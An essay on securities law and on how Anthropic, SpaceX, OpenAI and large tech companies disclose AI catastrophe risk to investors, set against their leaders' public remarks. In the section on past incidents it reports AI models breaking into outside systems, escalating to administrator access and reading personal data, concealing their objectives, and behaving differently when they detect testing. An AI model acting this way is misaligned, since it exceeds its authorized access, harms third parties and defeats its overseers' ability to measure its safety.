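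Courts developed this defense under the name "bespeaks caution". In a well-known example, bondholders sued over $675 million of bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus had expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it didn't. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out the suit because the prospectus had also warned in detail about the casino's lack of a track record and the competition it faced. The judges added that cautions must be "substantive and tailored" to the prediction in question, so boilerplate would not be enough.

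Congress wrote a similar protection into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under this safe harbor, private plaintiffs can't win a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labeled it as one and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The SEC can still sue. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a newly listed company can use it for its annual reports but can rely only on the judges' older doctrine for its IPO prospectus.

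The exclusion matters because liability is strictest for prospectuses. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the document registering their shares contained a false statement of material fact or left out a material fact the rules required. They needn't prove that the company meant to deceive, and usually needn't have read the prospectus. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't. The Supreme Court has described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Buyers can recover at most the offering price, and the company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misstatement or omission made the shares fall.

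Companies may be able to keep such claims out of court by requiring shareholders to take them to private arbitration. Atkins recounted that in September 2025 the SEC dropped its unwritten practice of blocking offerings by companies with this requirement. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, had already forbidden mandatory arbitration of federal securities claims that summer. Atkins left open what Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, would do.

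An extinction warning adds little to these defenses because no one would be left to sue. Warnings about accidents, new laws and angry customers protect a company more. How much even these reduce lawsuits in practice is a question for the accounting research.

### Where the protection stops

A risk warning can itself mislead investors if it presents a risk as purely hypothetical when that risk has already come about. In March 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug, and in its next two quarterly reports it told investors that there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which warned that privacy failures *could* harm the business. The press revealed the bug in October and the shares fell. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court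 for the western states, let the shareholders' suit go ahead on the ground that these warnings could have misled investors. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court extended the principle in 2023. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had warned that people might improperly obtain its users' data, when the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about damage to its business, which had not yet occurred, but the court let the suit proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but after hearing arguments it dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it.

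Other courts are more lenient. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighboring states, treats risk factors as statements about the future from which a reasonable investor should infer nothing about the present. *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* (Ervine, 2026) describes how the court applied that view in *Newtyn Partners* to a company that had warned about losing any of its ten biggest clients without mentioning that some were thinking of leaving. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are all based in California, where the stricter rule applies.

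Warnings about the forerunners of extinction can be misleading in this way, although a warning about extinction itself can't, because extinction can't have happened already. An AI developer that writes that its agents "could" attack outside computers, after some of them have done so, is in much the same position as Alphabet was. This is a real concern, because Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe.

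To avoid this problem, Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026) recommends opening the risk factors section with a statement that risk factors are management's opinions and make no factual claims about the past. The firm's model wording adds that any past events are "by way of example only". Ervine endorsed the idea but told companies to stay careful because private plaintiffs will keep bringing these claims. A general disclaimer would probably not protect a company that knew about a specific incident and described it as a possibility, since judges who demand tailored warnings are unlikely to accept an untailored disclaimer.

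The advice draws on *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned statements of opinion in a prospectus. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it includes a false claim of fact, or if it misleads a reasonable reader by omitting facts about its basis. For instance, a company that writes "we believe we are obeying the law" misleads people if it never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers told it the opposite.

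The case fits AI developers well if safety takes the place of law. "We believe our safeguards are appropriate" is an opinion, and a company that published it against the considered advice of its own safety staff would risk liability. The Court noted, however, that companies often weigh conflicting views, and that leaving out one employee's doubts doesn't make an opinion misleading. So a lot would depend on whether Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was one scientist's view or, as Marks suggested, typical of the senior staff.

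In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. They need a half-truth, meaning a statement that the omission made misleading. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil, and international regulators were about to restrict the fuel's use in ships. The company didn't discuss the effect on its business, and when it later reported a fall in storage contracts, its shares lost about 40% in a day.

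Under the ruling, private investors cannot sue for fraud solely because a company's annual report omits a material danger, although the SEC may still take action. If the company leaves the same danger out of its prospectus, buyers can sue under Section 11, which expressly covers the omission of required facts.

### Can a podcast be used against a prospectus?

Executives' remarks can themselves have legal consequences. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million, although a jury later cleared him in a suit by shareholders. A remark can also serve as evidence about a filing. Such evidence is especially useful to plaintiffs early in a case, because the 1995 act generally stops them from demanding a company's internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. Until then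 they have to rely on public material such as interviews, essays and former employees' posts.

Suppose an AI developer's prospectus said the company believed its safeguards were adequate for the models it planned to build, while its chief executive was writing that they weren't. Buyers would have a strong claim, because they could quote him to show that the company didn't hold its stated opinion or had left out facts that contradicted it. In a fraud case over a later annual report, they could use the same words to show that he knew the report was misleading. A claim that the filing omitted his estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be much weaker. Item 105 doesn't require such an estimate, and a personal guess about an ill-defined event is unlikely to count as a fact the company had to disclose.

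The remark also helps the defense. If millions of people have read that Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25%, a company can argue that repeating it would not have changed the total mix of information. Under Section 11, a buyer who knew about an omission at the time of purchase can't recover. Courts generally accept the argument that investors already knew only if the truth reached them with enough force to offset the misleading statement. One answer on a podcast probably wouldn't be enough, but months of headlines might be. Perversely, a company may be legally required to disclose less in writing if its chief executive's warnings are widely publicized.

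In 2004, shortly before Google went public, *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders. The law restricts what a company may tell prospective buyers outside the prospectus during that period, so Google reprinted the whole interview as an appendix to the prospectus. This made the interview subject to the same liability as the rest of the document. An AI company could do the same with its chief executive's essays.

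Conversely, a filing can undermine a leader's remark. If a leader tells an interviewer that everything is under control while the company's annual report concedes that its safeguards are failing, shareholders could cite the report as evidence that he knew better. But judges tend to dismiss vague optimism as salesmanship that no investor relies on, and the company would point out that it had published the truth. A leader who exaggerated the danger could in theory face a suit from people who sold their shares too cheaply, like the shareholders in *Basic*, but they would have to prove that he didn't believe his own warning. California's separate rule on false statements about catastrophic risk protects the public and doesn't depend on anyone having bought shares.

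SEC staff can raise these discrepancies before any investor does. They read interviews as well as filings, and they sometimes ask companies to explain differences between the two. The agency publishes that correspondence after it finishes a review, so the public will eventually be able to see whether the staff asked Anthropic about the 25% figure.

### Should a prospectus warn of the end of humanity?

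Securities lawyers began discussing the question half-jokingly in early 2026, when three AI companies were reportedly preparing to go public and the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine had been writing about bonds that would pay out after an AI catastrophe. In her February 4 post "Judgment Day", Ervine wondered whether "our AI might destroy humanity" would appear among the risk factors.

Her arguments against disclosing the risk were the one about lawsuits and that nobody in such a future would worry about a brokerage account. Her arguments for disclosing it were that this is the worst risk of all and that the companies' own chief executives talk about it. She thought it would be strange for a company to promise in its prospectus that AI could transform the world for the better and never mention that AI could end the world.

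That second argument is stronger than its light tone suggests because it concerns half-truths. A company needn't discuss the fate of civilization, but once it tells buyers that its technology may cure diseases and remake the economy, it has raised the subject of AI's effects on the world. Leaving out the possible harms then starts to look like the kind of omission that *Macquarie* still allows investors to sue over. A judge might not agree, since courts often treat grand visions of the future as salesmanship too.

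The existing filings Ervine found contained warnings about reputation but offered little to copy. She summed up the logic as a warning that investors may lose money if customers come to believe the company's AI might destroy humanity. She thought this was probably the right answer legally, but hoped AI companies would find a better way to put it.

Atkins gave his speech less than two weeks later, and his ideas point the other way. Human extinction clearly fits his category of widely publicized events that would affect most companies. Under a shared list of general risks, it might be listed with hurricanes in a document that an AI developer only refers to. Under his proposed safe harbor, a developer could argue that it needn't mention extinction at all. His examples were geopolitics, legislation and natural disasters, and he may not have had AI in mind. But unless the SEC wrote an exception,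 the same wording would benefit companies that build AI as well as companies that are only harmed by it.

Business groups asked the SEC for new safe harbors and investors objected, Bloomberg Government reported in *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. The New York City Comptroller's Office, which oversees the city's pension investments, told the agency that "liability drives reliability". Lawyers at Labaton, a firm that represents shareholders, doubted that a shared list would even shorten the filings. They argued in *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* that companies rely on long lists of risks to defend themselves against shareholder suits and would probably go on writing them. The lawyers have an interest in preserving those suits, but what companies did after 2020 supports their prediction.

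## What did Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI tell investors?

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, which fill 93 of its 335 pages by Ortutay's count. SpaceX's prospectus, filed in May 2026, has 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250. OpenAI has written a prospectus but hasn't published it.

Many of the risks on Anthropic's list could apply to any fast-growing technology company. It depends on a few large customers, it may not secure enough computing power, and people may object to new data centers. Other risks are specific to Anthropic, and Nolan highlighted its dispute with the Pentagon, the possibility of nationalization and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

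Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO filing, and Reuters saw a later version in September. That version had roughly 80 pages of risk factors and 48 on the business, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times. It contained the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Coxon and Hubinger had posted their warnings about three weeks earlier. A company must release its confidential drafts before it markets its shares, so a comparison with the June draft would show whether the phrase came before or after those posts.

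### How Anthropic wrote about the end of humanity

In the heavily qualified sentence that made headlines, Anthropic reports that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others, that advanced AI could pose such risks.

Strictly, Anthropic says only that people have raised concerns, which is true whether the danger is enormous or imaginary. If the sentence had begun "we believe", it would have been an opinion of the kind the Supreme Court discussed in *Omnicare*, and investors could have asked whether the company really held it and on what basis. As written, it contains hardly anything they could test. It also doesn't identify who inside the company is worried, which could be two junior engineers or most of the senior staff.

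The concern is that AI systems "could" pose risks. A risk is already something that may not happen, so "could" qualifies the warning a second time.

The warning is also conditional, since the danger arises if developers don't use "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". This is close to a truism, because if the appropriate safeguards are the ones that prevent a catastrophe, a catastrophe can only happen without them. The wording also suggests that somebody knows what the appropriate safeguards are, but Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

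Anthropic adds that the risk is greatest if people misuse, replicate or weaponize the systems, or let them run "with a high degree of autonomy". By its own account, this last condition is already coming true. ABC News quotes another passage in which the company describes AI systems taking consequential actions "with less human oversight". The two passages are much more alarming together than either is alone, but readers have to connect them themselves in a 93-page document.

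In fairness, the words "within our organization" make the disclosure more than boilerplate. Very few companies could truthfully write that their own people, not just some experts, worry that products like theirs might end humanity.

Anthropic mostly describes the danger in terms of its own finances. Ortutay quotes its warning that AI which contributes to its own development could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which Anthropic says could adversely affect its business. That is a strange way to describe a company losing the ability to tell whether its products are dangerous, although it is what Item 105 requires.

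Anthropic could have written a blunter version: "Our chief executive has publicly estimated a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. Our head of alignment science puts the chance that it kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and has written that we have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence." Both sentences only report what someone said, so the company wouldn't have had to endorse the estimates. The law probably doesn't require Anthropic to repeat them, but an investor would learn more from these two sentences than from the one in the prospectus.

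Mowshowitz went further and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" by treating alignment problems as mostly prosaic. He is right about the sentence on existential risk, but less fair about the passages describing what Anthropic's models have already done.

### No percentage, and one near-date

The sentence has no percentage or date, and neither do the other passages on catastrophe that ABC News, Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote. Reporters who put the end of humanity in their headlines would very likely have included a number if Anthropic had supplied one. Nolan's range of 10% to 25% comes from Amodei's public remarks.

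Anthropic came closest to giving a date on November 2, a week after the filing, when it amended its prospectus to add third-quarter results and a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy. It warned that, on its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This means its models may soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

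Investors can learn from the prospectus that Anthropic is counting on AI to do AI research and may "imminently" cross one of its own thresholds. That is a strong word for a securities filing, and it concerns the process that worries some of the company's own scientists. Hubinger's estimate was about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems build their successors. Mowshowitz, who read the original version closely, thought that "closing the loop" in this way was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. The quoted text does not mention that the head of alignment science regards this process as the way everyone might die.

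### What has already gone wrong

Anthropic was much more direct about past events. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

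These are presumably among the incidents Amodei mentioned in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had seen less severe versions of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reported them as events that had happened, avoiding the mistake Alphabet made over Google+.

The reassurance at the end is weaker than it sounds, though. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer because it is trying too hard at its task does the same damage as one with plans of its own. The reassurance also depends on Anthropic's ability to tell the two apart. Nolan quotes the company's warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the September draft, Anthropic also wrote that a model may realize when it is being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our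 ability to assess model safety".

This admission matters more than it may seem, because a model can misbehave more often than its predecessor and still get the same test score. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its tasks and the tests catch half of the cases, the company measures 1%. If the next model misbehaves in 4% of its tasks but hides it better, so that the tests catch only a quarter of the cases, the company measures 1% again.

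Pachocki's doubts in September were based on much the same technical problem, though he drew a conclusion about the whole industry and Anthropic listed the problem as a risk to its shares.

Anthropic also relies increasingly on its models to do the checking. They write a large share of its code and do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", according to a passage Nolan quotes. The company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Mills also cites a risk from the filing that models working on their own may act faster than human reviewers can follow.

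Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News, and that it expects future models to show them too. In July 2023 Amodei had told senators that AI might enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. Meaningful help isn't the same as enabling anyone to make such weapons, so the prospectus doesn't prove his forecast right, but a little over three years later the company was reporting part of it as fact.

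The prospectus indicates only once how large a catastrophe might be. Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident would be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. For scale, insurers covered about $137 billion of losses from natural disasters worldwide in 2024, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re. Amodei's essay on the internet botnet imagined hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is roughly in line with the prospectus. Of the two factors that *Basic* weighs, investors therefore have a rough idea of the magnitude but no indication of the probability.

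Anthropic also warned that its public statements may be used in litigation, which means it expected people to compare what its leaders say with what it files. Lawyers would have included the warning for ordinary reasons, since plaintiffs routinely quote executives.

### The cost of slowing down

Amodei argues publicly for slowing down so that safety work has time to catch up. In its prospectus, Anthropic presented the same shortage of time as a commercial problem. It conceded that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures because its success depends on having the best models. In the September draft, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

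In that draft, Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns unclear, but didn't disclose how much it spends on it. Yet earlier in September, The Straits Times notes, the company had publicly said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Investors could use that figure because it is specific to the company and they could check it again next year.

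Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year. Mills points out that some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut back fairly quickly. A long pause would therefore cost Anthropic a great deal, even if its leaders thought it necessary. Even without a pause, the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion.

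Mowshowitz inferred from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. If Mowshowitz read the document correctly, Anthropic had described itself to investors as more commercial than it turned out to be. That mismatch may matter more to someone buying shares than the omission of a probability, because it concerns what management will do with the money.

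### The founders' letter

Anthropic also discusses danger outside the prospectus's risk factors, in a letter from its founders to prospective shareholders. Ortutay reports that they describe AI as a way to harness cognition and add that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The letter is part of the registration statement, so it carries the same liability as the rest of the filing, as did the *Playboy* interview that Google reprinted in its own registration statement.

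Here and in the pages describing its business, Anthropic treats harm to the public as a harm in itself, whatever its effect on the share price. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) collects some of the passages. Anthropic warns that people may use AI to design biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, that authoritarian governments may use it to build surveillance states that are harder to dislodge, and that the economic disruption may exceed what earlier technologies caused.

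Turner also quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that AI has "unusually large externalities", which are costs and benefits that fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Anthropic concedes that dealing with them properly partly conflicts with the "natural incentives" of a company run for profit. Its remedy is its unusual structure, which it describes on the cover of the prospectus. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz doubts that this structure protects anyone from AI in particular. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule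 it.

In the passages that Turner quotes, people cause the harm. Terrorists and dictators misuse the technology, and employers presumably cause much of the disruption. These passages don't mention the danger that Amodei put first in his January essay, a model with hostile goals of its own. One passage describes "strict guardrails" that Anthropic designed to block misuse, but in the risk factors the company concedes that people have already got around its safeguards. Both can be true, but a buyer who stopped reading before the risk factors would be more confident in the safeguards than she should be.

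Turner took the letter as evidence that Anthropic is asking investors to believe in something far outside normal technology, and that ordinary commercial incentives almost certainly can't manage the consequences. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized the company for writing at great length about dangers to shareholders and very little about dangers to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. This is a bit hard on Anthropic, because the form covers risks to shareholders, but it is a good criticism of the form. The founders' letter shows that a company may write about outsiders in a prospectus, but nothing obliges the next company to do so.

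### SpaceX and Musk

SpaceX filed its prospectus on May 20, 2026. It covers the rockets, the satellites and xAI together, so only some of the 38 pages of risk factors are about AI. AI is still a major part of the business. On the cover of its registration statement, SpaceX gave its industry code as 7370, which the SEC uses for computer programming and data processing.

Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and his shares let him elect a majority of the board. As chief executive, he must also sign the registration statement. So if the document omits one of his views about AI, it isn't because the board outvoted him.

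Musk's best-known view, that AI could end humanity, seems to be missing from SpaceX's filing. The September Reuters story, which compared the length of the two companies' risk factors, said that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. A month later, Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". The reporters were comparing prospectuses months after SpaceX filed, and neither article made an exception for it, which would be very odd if SpaceX had warned of human extinction. They might not have mentioned a milder passage about AI systems that behave unpredictably or cause injuries, but such a passage would fall well short of what Musk has said.

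Musk had put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20% well before SpaceX filed, and two months after the filing he forecast that humans probably won't be in charge in ten years. SpaceX investors might reasonably want to know that the man who controls the company expects this.

The omission of Musk's percentages is probably lawful. They are personal guesses about loosely defined events, and newspapers have reported them for years. His claim that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to also supports a legal argument for leaving them out. If he's right, the danger is the same whether or not anyone buys SpaceX shares, which makes it the sort of general risk that the SEC discourages companies from dwelling on. But xAI builds frontier models itself, so it presumably adds to the danger, which weakens the argument.

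xAI also had plenty of ordinary trouble to think about. In July 2025 its Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X, and around the following New Year it produced sexualized images of real people, which led regulators in several countries to investigate. Problems like these are likely, easy to describe and expensive, and they fit Item 105 without any strain. A prospectus could deal with content, regulation and reputation in full and never touch on anything Musk has said about the fate of humanity.

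Reuters found SpaceX's prospectus more cautious than Musk's promises about the business, as one would expect, since lawyers have to list the reasons those promises may not be met. That caution makes it more interesting that the prospectus doesn't mention extinction and is less alarming than Musk's own warnings. The lawyers who drafted it seem to have removed both his most optimistic and his most pessimistic views.

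### OpenAI's unpublished draft and its older warning

OpenAI sent the SEC a draft filing in June 2026 but doesn't have to publish it until about two weeks before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026 on safety grounds, so the risk factors that OpenAI's lawyers wrote this year remain private.

Altman's reason for not yet taking OpenAI public is a sort of disclosure too, since he apparently thought that safety called for waiting. Anthropic's founders told investors that safety is in some tension with the normal governance of a public company, but they went ahead, using special share classes and a trust. A skeptic would add that waiting also spares OpenAI from publishing its finances and making its own disclosure about the risk to humanity, and both motives could be real.

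OpenAI has warned investors publicly before, though in a very different kind of document. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit, and it later published part of the investors' agreement in a prominent box on its website. OpenAI warned investors there that they could lose their entire investment, and that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. It said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

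This warning is stranger than anything in Anthropic's quoted risk factors, and in one way more penetrating. Most AI risk factors are about how much of the economy the company will get, on the assumption that the economy will carry on roughly as it is. OpenAI told its backers that this assumption might fail. It also plainly told them that its mission came before their returns, which is a real cost to shareholders.

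But the box on OpenAI's website doesn't mention anyone dying. Its uncertainty about money is compatible with a world so rich that money hardly matters, which is how many people at the company seem to have imagined success. In 2023, Altman was also saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". An investor who read only the box would have learned that she might lose her investment, but not that the chief executive thought AI might kill everyone.

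The warning also applied to a structure that no longer exists. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares with uncapped returns, and it would be hard to ask people to treat those as a donation. The legal requirements were looser too, because the warning was written for a private sale. Private investors can sue for fraud, but the near-automatic liability for a false prospectus doesn't apply to private sales, and Item 105 didn't dictate what OpenAI had to cover. OpenAI wrote the warning voluntarily, perhaps partly to protect itself from investors who might object when the mission cost them money.

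### The three companies on the six points

The table compares each company's investor document with what its chief executive has said. "Match" means roughly the same claim appears in both, and "omitted" means the leader's claim is missing from the document. For OpenAI, the document is its old warning to private investors.

| Point | Anthropic and Amodei | SpaceX and Musk | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
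| Harm | Match: cyberattacks, weapons and existential risk, the last as a concern that people have raised | Omitted: no extinction warning, judging by Reuters and Mills | Omitted: investors lose their money, or money loses its role |
| Cause | Match: its own models, misuse, or an accident at a rival | Omitted | Partial: the arrival of AGI, but not how it might do harm |
| Likelihood | Omitted | Omitted | Neither gives one |
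| Timing | Partial: "imminently" for AI-accelerated research, no date for a catastrophe | Omitted | Neither gives one |
| Safeguards | Match: incomplete, already circumvented, harder to test | Unclear | Omitted |
| Who is hurt | Partial: humanity in places, mostly the company | Omitted: shareholders | Omitted: investors |

None of the scores is a contradiction. Anthropic could easily have contradicted Amodei's warnings by calling its safeguards adequate, but it did the opposite. SpaceX's omission of likelihood and timing matters more than Anthropic's, because Musk has given a date for losing control, while Amodei gave no date with his 25% estimate.

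Anthropic's first score is the most open to dispute. If a match requires the company itself to say that AI might end humanity, the score should be "partial", because Anthropic says only that people are worried about it. I scored it as a match because some of those people are Anthropic's own staff and the warning appears in a document its chief executive signed.

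## What do the listed technology companies and other investors in AI disclose?

The large listed technology companies had many chances to warn investors of a catastrophe before Anthropic did, because they revise their risk factors every year and have spent heavily on AI throughout the boom.

These companies are exposed to the danger as developers of AI, as investors in other developers, or as both. Alphabet and Meta build frontier models, so their shareholders need to know what those models might do. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank hold large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, so their shareholders need to know what those developers' models might do and whether the people building them are worried. Alphabet is also an investor because it owns part of Anthropic.

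### Alphabet and Meta

In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025, filed in February 2026, Alphabet told investors that it is developing frontier AI models. The statement appears in a risk factor about competition, where the company warns that rivals might build better or cheaper models.

Alphabet discussed AI's effects on other people under a separate heading about reputation and liability. Its strongest statement there was that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", which is hardly a warning because those effects could be good or bad. More usefully, Alphabet conceded in the same paragraph that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise, and that its own tools might harm human rights, privacy or employment. But the harms it listed are all ones that societies already live with.

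Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory that builds these models, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has said that AI could be "terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, not Hassabis, signs Alphabet's annual report, and he told the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. The report is much closer to Pichai's view, since Alphabet wrote at length about falling behind and only briefly about harm.

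On April 29, 2026, Meta (2026) published its quarterly results with a statement from Mark Zuckerberg that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". The next day, it filed a quarterly report with the SEC that listed superintelligence, between generative AI and "younger users", among the subjects that attract attention from journalists, legislators and regulators. The risk described in this passage is bad publicity for Meta.

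The same report has a risk factor on "catastrophic events and crises". Meta listed pandemics, earthquakes, terrorism, war, power cuts and cyberattacks, but not AI. It gave Covid-19 as its example because the pandemic had made demand for advertising volatile. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he found the concern about AI and bioweapons reasonable, so he would presumably accept that AI could one day cause a pandemic. But the risk factor is about interruptions to the business, and the cause of a pandemic hardly matters for that.

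Meta had used stronger language about AI in its annual report for 2024. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote its admission that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. Meta was then giving away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers needed to run a copy. It added that it couldn't guarantee that people wouldn't use its technology for cyberattacks or in other ways that threaten safety. This is a substantive disclosure because it tells investors about a risk particular to Meta's strategy, which is that the company can't take back a model it has released. It also fits Zuckerberg's public statements, because he worries more about untrustworthy governments and companies than about AI that deceives its makers.

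### How the wording changed after 2023

Microsoft published its latest annual report at the end of July 2026, shortly after the news that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The report's AI risk factor doesn't mention the attack. Its strongest warning is that inadequate practices "by Microsoft or others" could lead to incidents that "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society".

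Microsoft had already written that sentence, almost word for word, in its annual report of July 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only four months earlier, and few people used AI agents then. Models have since become much more capable, but Microsoft's description of the worst they might do is the same.

Microsoft did change the text around it. In 2023 it told investors that the AI in its products might come from others, "including our strategic partner, OpenAI". In 2026 it said only that the technology might come from Microsoft or third parties. OpenAI's name now appears in a risk factor about acquisitions and alliances. The change may simply reflect that Microsoft now offers models from several developers and trains more of its own. Still, someone who reads only the AI risk factor no longer learns whose models Microsoft has relied on most.

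Microsoft's filing has also become more candid. In 2023 it warned that its reputation might suffer *if* its AI had unintended consequences. In 2026 it wrote that it has "experienced, and expect[s] to continue to experience" such cases, including AI that operated in ways inconsistent with Microsoft's responsible AI policies. It thereby avoided Alphabet's mistake over Google+, which was to present a problem as hypothetical after it had occurred.

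But Microsoft gave no example of the AI failures it says it has experienced, although the same report describes a cyberattack in detail. Its cybersecurity pages explain that in late November 2023 hackers linked to a foreign state got into an old test account by password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts. The hackers then read company email and reached some of Microsoft's source code.

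Microsoft also added newer risks, warning that agents may need human oversight because they can act on their own, and that people may become harmfully dependent on AI companions. Its section on regulation listed "frontier model safety" among the subjects on which governments may pass laws and restrict advanced models. Oddly, Microsoft warned investors about laws against dangerous models without having told them that the models might be dangerous.

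Alphabet's wording has changed less. In its February 2023 report, the company said in general terms that AI products raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. By early 2024 it had added a separate AI risk factor with the phrase about broad effects on society. Both remained in February 2026, and the main additions since early 2024 have been to the list of everyday harms, such as risks to children.

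### Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank

Amazon (2026) mentioned AI many times in the risk factors of its annual report for 2025, as a source of new competitors, an investment that might not pay off, a reason for copyright suits and a cause of trouble with public opinion. It came closest to describing dangerous AI in a clause about hackers, who might get around its security "by use of developing technologies such as artificial intelligence". Its warning that products might injure or kill people was about the goods it makes and sells. Amazon didn't name Anthropic in its risk factors.

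Amazon opened its risk factors section by saying that the risk factors were beliefs and opinions, and that its references to past events were only examples. The law firm Gibson Dunn recommends this kind of disclaimer. In Amazon's case, it covers hardly any past AI events.

Yet Anthropic now matters a great deal to Amazon's shareholders. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments for a single quarter. For the next quarter, Amazon (2026) reported total net income of $62.6 billion and pre-tax non-operating income of $53.4 billion, mostly from its Anthropic investments. Federal tax at 21% would leave about $42 billion of that $53.4 billion, or roughly two-thirds of the quarter's profit. Amazon's shareholders therefore probably made more that quarter from Anthropic's rising value than from all of Amazon's own operations.

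Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, warned in its annual report, filed in early 2025, that AI "poses emerging legal, social, and ethical issues" that could slow its adoption and hurt Nvidia's business. It also warned that governments worried about the misuse of AI might restrict chip sales, as the United States had already done with sales to China. On the six points, Nvidia named a vague harm to society, gave no likelihood or date, and identified no one who would be harmed more than Nvidia itself. The filing doesn't conflict with the views of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and is if anything more cautious, since he said he had never worried about the technology.

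In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In its next quarterly report, it cautioned shareholders that there was no assurance the deal would go through. The risk it disclosed there is separate from any risk posed by OpenAI's technology.

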